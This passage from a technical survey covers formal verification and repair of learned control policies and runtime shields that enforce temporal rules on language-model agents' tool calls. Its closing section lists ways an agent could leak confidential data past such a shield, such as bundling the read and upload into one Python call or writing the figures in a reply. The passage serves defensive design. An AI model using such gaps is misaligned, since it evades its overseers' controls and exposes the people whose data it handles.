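| Retrained on violations of the certificate as well | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |

The certificate helped the repair, even though the monitor that used it collected fewer new training states (548, against 878 for the one that looked only for unsafe states). This is probably because B falls when the controller makes the mistake, before the collision, while a different action can still help. But the third condition failed about 9% of the time on the test runs, so the repaired pair was not a proof even for those runs. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee correctness, and they recommend it only for policies that already have a safety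 rate of at least 90%.

In the second test, a ship with a six-dimensional state had to avoid 32 others. The original policy was safe almost all the time, but its learned certificate, a barrier function, often violated the barrier conditions. Repairing only the certificate greatly reduced the number of violations.

### Random disturbances

If the wind can push a drone in any direction, a certificate may not be able to rule out a collision entirely. It can still limit the probability of one. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, do this for policies that must reach a target region and avoid unsafe states on the way. Their certificate is a function V that meets four conditions for a chosen probability p below 1:

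- V ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, and functions like V are called supermartingale certificates. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1/10. With p = 0.9, every unsafe state has V ≥ 10, so the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.1. Because V also decreases by ε in expectation at each step, the system cannot run forever without reaching either the target or an unsafe state, so it reaches the target with probability at least 0.9.

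The required value in unsafe states grows as p approaches 1. It is 1,000 for p = 0.999, and no finite value is enough for p = 1. This certificate therefore cannot give the absolute guarantee that a barrier function gives if there are unsafe states to avoid.

To verify the fourth condition, a program lays a grid over the states and checks a stricter version at the grid points:

expected next value of V < V(x) − τK.

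Here τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. K depends on how steeply the dynamics, the policy and V can change. The margin τK accounts for any change between grid points. The loss also penalizes steep networks, because a smaller K permits a coarser grid. The grid still grows as fast with the number of dimensions as the grid for a grid-based shield. With 100 points per dimension, an eight-dimensional system like the drone would need 10^16 points.

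Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and gave each attempt three hours. They first trained the policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, for 100 rounds in the main experiment and only 20 in the repair experiment. The table shows the highest probability p that the verifier could prove:

| Task | Well-trained start | Poorly trained start, policy fixed | Poorly trained start, policy repaired |
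|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The two successful repairs took only four and three rounds. A failed repair does not prove that no certifiable policy exists. For the pendulum, the loop started from the poorly trained policy and ended without a certificate after seven rounds, although the first column shows that a policy with a 92.1% guarantee exists. For the two-dimensional system, the worse starting policy unexpectedly led to the higher guarantee. The percentages therefore depend on how well the search went as well as on the task, and the true probabilities may be higher.

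Without the target region and with ε = 0, the method's conditions become those of a *stochastic barrier function*, which limits only the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### Certificates for temporal specifications

For a rule that needs memory, the certificate takes the automaton's state as a second input, so it is in effect a separate function of the system's state for each automaton state. Two papers from spring 2025 extend this beyond safety to every LTL specification and give a lower bound on the probability that the system satisfies the specification. Each paper presents its certificate as the first of its kind.

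*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) splits the proof into two parts. One function limits the probability that the system ever leaves a region I. A second proves that the system satisfies the specification with probability 1 if it stays in I. The paper's example is a random walk that starts at 10, goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and stops for good at 0. The specification is to reach 0.

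Let I contain the numbers from 0 to 49. The first function bounds the probability of ever reaching 50 by about 0.38. The second, 50 − x, falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the walk cannot stay between 1 and 49 forever. It therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62. The true probability is about 0.67, and extending I to 99 raises the bound to 0.66.

Abate and colleagues prove that a suitable region always exists for a large class of specifications, those for which adding or removing a finite beginning of a run doesn't change whether the run satisfies the specification. A safety rule belongs to this class once it has an automaton, because a run that enters the error state never leaves it. The bound can come as close as desired to the true probability, and for finite systems it can be exact. In practice, the search can still miss a suitable region, because their program looks only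 for functions and policies that are polynomials of a chosen degree, and the right ones may not be polynomials.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different automaton, in which a run satisfies the specification if it visits certain states infinitely often. Its program also uses polynomials, which turn the search for a certificate into a system of inequalities for a solver. The tests used random walks, so they do not show how the program would perform on a robot.

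Polynomial certificates are poorly suited to neural policies. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses neural certificates instead and verifies them by computing bounds on the networks' outputs over whole regions. In one example, a neural policy balances a randomly disturbed pendulum, and the certificate bounds the probability that the pendulum avoids the forbidden regions, reaches its target and stays there. The method certifies a given policy but does not repair it.

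### When the certificate's model is wrong

On a wet road with b = 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a certificate computed for b = 5 would let it brake far too late. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, prepare for such errors by using several models. Each model combines equations for the car's motion, a control program and a machine-checked safety proof. When a designer changes the equations, their method updates the control program and the proof to match.

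At runtime, the system takes only actions that are safe in every remaining model, and it discards a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. The car would at first keep the 80 metres required on a wet road. If it then braked at 5 m/s², it could rule out the wet model and keep only 40 metres. One version of the algorithm favours actions that rule out models. The guarantee holds only if one of the initial models is accurate.

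When dynamics are random, a single observation rarely contradicts a model, so the monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence over many steps. In the paper's example, a robot either moves 0.01 towards a target or slips back 0.01 at each step. The model puts the probability of a slip at 1/4, so the robot's distance to the target should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor assigns a score of 3/4 to a slip and −1/4 to a step forward, which averages 0 if the model is right.

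The monitor starts with a value of 1, called its wealth, and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λ × score, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.4, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.3 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.9. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the wealth is a supermartingale, so an alarm set to go off at 100 has at most a 1% probability of a false alarm, however long the robot runs. If a slope raised the probability of a slip to 3/4, the wealth would typically reach 100 after about 27 steps.

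This bound covers false alarms but not missed alarms. The monitor can test the certificate only in states the system visits. It also needs several bad steps before it can react, so the alarm may come too late where a single bad step can cause a crash.

### Extracting a simpler policy

A *decision tree* is one possible simpler policy. It picks an action by applying a series of tests such as "v ≤ 20", so each possible sequence of results assigns a single action to a box of states. To extract a tree, a program records the neural policy's actions in many states and fits a tree that reproduces them as closely as possible.

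Suppose the tree for the continuous car brakes fully within 35 metres of the wall at speeds up to 20 m/s, and within 90 metres at speeds from 20 to 30 m/s. A verifier finds that a car travelling at 20 m/s hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Changing 35 to 40 repairs the tree and leaves the rule for higher speeds unchanged. Retraining a network does not guarantee that its behaviour at other speeds stays the same. However, the tree brakes at 90 metres even at 21 m/s, when about 44 would be enough. Adding more questions to the tree would reduce this extra distance but make the tree larger.

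The proof covers the tree, not the network it came from. The designer therefore has to run the tree and accept its lower performance.

Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a form of extraction that keeps the network's exact decisions. A program computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over a region of states. If the bounds determine which action the network picks, the region is finished. If not, the program splits the region and repeats the check. A proof based on the finished regions applies to the network itself, but a complicated network may need very many regions.

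### Finite-state controllers for policies with memory

A policy that sees only part of the state often needs memory. In a neural network, this memory is a list of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replace it with a few memory nodes. This produces a *finite-state controller*, a table that gives the probabilities of the next action and the next node for each combination of node and observation. They credit Carr and colleagues with first extracting such controllers to obtain verified policies.

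Lexpop first trains a neural policy with memory in a simulator. It then extracts a controller from recorded runs in one of two ways. The first uses an automata-learning algorithm called Alergia, which merges similar histories into one node, as in the learned shields of Waga and colleagues. The second trains another network, whose memory is limited to a chosen number of nodes, to imitate the policy. Lexpop then runs this network on every combination of node and observation to write out the controller as a table. Finally, a model checker computes the controller's exact value in the environment.

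The table compares the results with SAYNT, a planner that computes controllers directly from the model. Higher values are better. The last two rows are probabilities of reaching a target, and the others are rewards.

| Model | States | Neural policy (estimated) | Controller from Alergia (exact) | Controller from imitation (exact) | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
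| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| Network | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The imitating network needed only three memory nodes in each model. Training took about 23 minutes, and extraction took only another two to eight. The extracted controllers were clearly better than SAYNT's on the larger models, but SAYNT did better on the rocks model because it had full knowledge of the environment.

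The exact values still give no guarantee about the neural policies, whose values are estimates from 512 simulated runs. Close imitation would not change this. A controller that independently had a 99.9% chance of matching the network's action at each step would still differ from it at least once in about 45% of 600-step runs, and one different action can be enough to cause a violation.

### Repairing an extracted controller

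Lexpop can also repair a controller that has to work in many versions of an environment. Each time Lexpop extracts a controller from the neural policy, a verification tool finds the version in which the controller does worst. Lexpop adds that version to the training set, trains the policy further, and extracts a new controller. In a drone task with 3,200 versions, the resulting controllers reached an average worst-case value of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method that optimizes controllers directly. When Hudák and colleagues added random versions instead of the worst ones, training became unstable and the worst-case value was much lower.

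Extracting a controller from a neural policy can lose more performance here. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the gap between the neural policy and the extracted controller grew as the neural policy improved. A network trained to imitate the neural policy without the memory restriction performed as well as the policy, so the gap came from the controller's small number of nodes.

A program could also repair the extracted table directly, using the methods for finite-state controllers. But each entry applies to every state that produces the same observation, so forbidding a single action could rule out the only repair, as with probability bounds. Excluding whole controllers instead is infeasible because there are too many. For the 520,000-state drone model, with 889 observations and six actions, there are about 10^3,348 three-node controllers even without random choices. If the number of nodes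 is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether some controller achieves a given value.

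## What can be guaranteed for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a policy that writes its actions as text. Given a task and a record of everything so far, the model writes either a message or a *tool call*, a request for a program to do something such as read a file, send an email or book a flight. The program's output is added to the record, and the model writes its next message or call.

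Language-model agents are harder to verify than neural policies for robots, for two reasons. First, their state has no fixed size, because it includes the files, mailboxes and websites that the tools can change, as well as a record that grows with every call. Second, grids, reachability analysis and most certificates need a trusted model of how each action changes the state, and nobody has one for tool calls. Engineers can use equations of motion to bound how far a car travels in a second, but they have no comparable bound on what a Python program might do to a company's servers.

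However, a specification can ignore most of the state. If it only restricts which calls may follow which, the shield needs to track only the sequence of calls, and a designer can sort the calls into a few kinds. Like the hardware shield for the traffic lights, a shield for such a rule needs no model of the environment.

### A rule over tool calls

Consider the rule "never send data outside after reading a confidential file unless a person has approved". A program labels each event as *read* (the agent opens a confidential file), *approve* (a person gives approval), *send* (the agent sends data outside) or *other*. The safety automaton needs only two states besides the error state:

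| Current state | read | approve | send | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no confidential file read since the last approval | q1 | q0 | q0 | q0 |
| q1: confidential file read, no approval since | q1 | q0 | error | q1 |
| error | error | error | error | error |

In temporal logic, the rule is G(read → X(¬send W approve)). The operator W, "weak until", means that the agent sends nothing until someone approves, and never sends anything if nobody does.

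Suppose an agent has to email a summary of salaries to an outside accountant. Reading the salary file moves the automaton to q1, so the shield blocks the email until the agent asks for approval and a person grants it. If the agent then reads another confidential file, it needs a new approval. The English sentence doesn't specify this. It could also mean that an approval covers one email or lasts forever, and each interpretation needs a different automaton.

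Both q0 and q1 are winning states because the agent can always avoid sending anything. Checking one call ahead is therefore enough, unlike in the braking example. This changes if the rule sets a deadline, such as deleting a local copy within three calls of reading the file. If every attempt at deletion can fail, reading the file leads to a losing state, so the shield has to forbid the read.

### Rules checked by code

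*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for rules that ordinary code can check. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a preset action or ask the language model to reconsider. The checks run before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. A condition can examine earlier steps, but the designer has to program this by hand.

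In one test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. About two thirds of the other 89 came from two categories in which the agent had not written the requested flaw. But the rules flagged only three of the 25 programs involving side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly.

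In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for both tests from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules handle unforeseen risks. They also had a language model write rules from a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases but missed some sensitive files that the examples had not listed. One of its household rules banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

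*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a temporal logic with variables, which can express rules such as "every file the agent opens must later be closed". Before each call, a program adds the proposed call to the record and checks whether a rule is now definitely broken. It can check the file rule only at the end of the run, because until then the agent could still close the file.

The experiments covered seven models and 12 kinds of multi-step task with simple arithmetic tools. Each run's score was the weighted share of rules it satisfied. One version of the system blocked a violating call with a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. This raised the average score for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, but could not guarantee that the agent followed the rules. A stricter version, which ended the run after three violations of the same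 rule, produced the lowest scores for three models because they had no chance to recover.

Stopping an agent can also be unsafe. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run mid-transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For such tasks, the automaton would have to treat stopping as an action with consequences.

### Rules that need a model's judgement

Code can check a file's location or an email's address, but not whether a paragraph reveals something confidential. Some systems leave such questions to another language model.

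*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to extract temporal rules from policy documents. When an agent proposes an action, other models judge most of the relevant facts, and code then checks the rules. Each rule has a learned weight, and the shield blocks the action only if the weighted rules count against it strongly enough, so an action can break a rule and still pass. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and enforcing all of them strictly could cause many false alarms.

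The system judged recorded runs of web agents, including runs in which an attacker had manipulated the agent's memory or the web pages. About 91% of its verdicts were correct, and it identified 90.1% of the rule violations. In another test, it checked each step of an agent as it worked and gave feedback. The share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose on all six websites, for example from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a map site.

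*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a classical shield by limiting the runtime model to labelling. In its main example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, bans flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat left. Before deployment, language models translate the manual into temporal rules and constraints on the arguments of each call. An algorithm turns the temporal rules into a game between the agent and its environment and marks the unsafe calls in each state. A solver checks the arguments.

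While the agent works, a language model translates the task and any free-text tool outputs into fixed labels, and code makes every decision. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the check. It also keeps the agent from finishing until the agent has booked the trip or reached a preset number of calls. If the system has access to the model's next-word probabilities, it can also prevent the model from writing the name of a forbidden tool.

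In the tests, a task counted as a success only if the agent handled it correctly in all five attempts. With the shield, the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks rose from 34% to 61%, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks rose only from 23% to 26%. A task can fail even if no forbidden call got through, because the agent may not have finished it. The game's guarantee covers only the translated rules. The translation process tests these rules on example runs, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not prove the rules capture the whole manual.

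### Predicting violations

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to intervene before a violation is imminent. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The system describes the situation by a few true-or-false facts and estimates from recorded runs how often each combination follows another. This gives a Markov chain, from which a model checker computes the probability that the robot will stay safe. If it falls below a threshold θ, the system either stops the robot or adds a warning to the language model's prompt. These are the results in a simulated household:

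| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved much more useful work than stopping, but the model can ignore them. With enough recorded runs, the estimated probability would be within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence, provided that the chosen facts capture everything relevant. By the paper's calculation, this takes at least 185 runs, and in some cases about 100,000. The experiments show that the method can be useful, but they used 30 runs per task, which is too few for the guarantee to apply.

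Checking facts with code is also much faster than asking a model:

| System | What judges the facts | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | code | 58 of 333 flagged programs were harmless (17%) | about 3 ms per check |
| ShieldAgent | mostly models | 4.8% of safe runs | 31–34 s per run |
| ProbGuard | code, with learned probabilities | 0% of safe driving runs at θ = 0.3, 75% at 0.5, 100% at 0.7 | under 50 ms per decision in the household |

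The false alarm figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of alarms and the others are shares of safe runs. ProbGuard's figures also come from a driving system that does not use a language model. Elkoussy and Perez measure compliance and correct answers instead of false alarms, while Anand and colleagues measure task success and describe their shield's added delay as negligible.

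### Fine-tuning on a model checker's results

On the repair side, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, use a model checker to improve the language model itself. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model writes several plans for a driving task, each as a list of steps.
2. A program converts each plan into a finite-state controller, with the language model's help in matching the wording to a fixed list of facts and actions.
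3. A model checker combines the controller with a finite model of the traffic situation and counts how many of 15 specifications it satisfies.
4. Training adjusts the language model to prefer the plan that satisfies more specifications in each pair.

One plan for turning right at a traffic light was to check the light, look for cars from the left, look for pedestrians, and then turn. The model checker found a run in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left while the driver is checking for pedestrians. The plan has no second check to the left, so the driver turns into that car's path. After training, the language model wrote a plan to check for cars and pedestrians together, and this plan satisfied all the specifications.

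The model checker's proof covers the controller built from this plan, in the given traffic model, assuming that every action succeeds. As with extracted controllers, it does not cover the neural network that produced the plan. Yang and colleagues measured the improvement in the language model by testing it on driving tasks, including some not in the training data. The share of specifications satisfied rose from 60% to about 90%, which means a plan still violates about 1.5 of the 15 specifications on average.

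This training is also weaker than counterexample-guided repair because it uses only the number of satisfied specifications, not the counterexample. The model can still make the same mistake in a later plan. Since all specifications count equally, a plan that endangers pedestrians can rank above one that breaks two minor rules.

A designer who needs a guarantee must check every new plan before the agent carries it out. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a system called CaMeLoT does this by translating an agent's plan into a finite-state system and checking it against temporal rules. If a plan fails the check, the language model can write another, as in the repair of formal models.

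Elkoussy and Perez train on the tool calls themselves, using their compliance score as half of the reward. On the full benchmark, a small model's average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. On task patterns excluded from training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%. The trained model still broke rules, so any guarantee would have to come from a runtime check.

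### What enforcement at the tool interface guarantees

If every tool call passes through a shield that executes it only when the automaton would stay out of its error state, then the executed calls, as labelled, never break the rule. The proof is the same induction as for a finite-state shield, so the guarantee holds for any language model and any text the model has read.

Whether any confidential data gets out depends on the labels. In the salary example, the shield could miss a leak in several ways:

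- The agent runs a Python program that reads the salary file and uploads it. The shield sees a single call labelled *other*.
- Someone has copied the salaries into a file that is not marked confidential, so reading it doesn't count as *read*.
- The agent saves the summary in a shared folder that the accountant can open, and the label *send* covers only emails.
- The agent writes the figures in its reply to an outside user. A shield that checks only tool calls, like that of Anand and colleagues, does not examine replies.

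More careful labelling can close some of these gaps, but it can also block harmless programs. If the designer labels every Python program as a *read* followed by a *send*, the automaton blocks all of them, even one that only adds up a column of numbers. Analysing each program's text is more selective but less reliable. One of AgentSpec's example checks detects file deletion by looking for the command "rm", so it can miss programs that delete files in other ways.

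The designer can instead limit what the tool can do. If Python programs run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network connection and no access to confidential files, they cannot read the salaries or send them anywhere. The label *other* is then correct as long as the sandbox works as intended.
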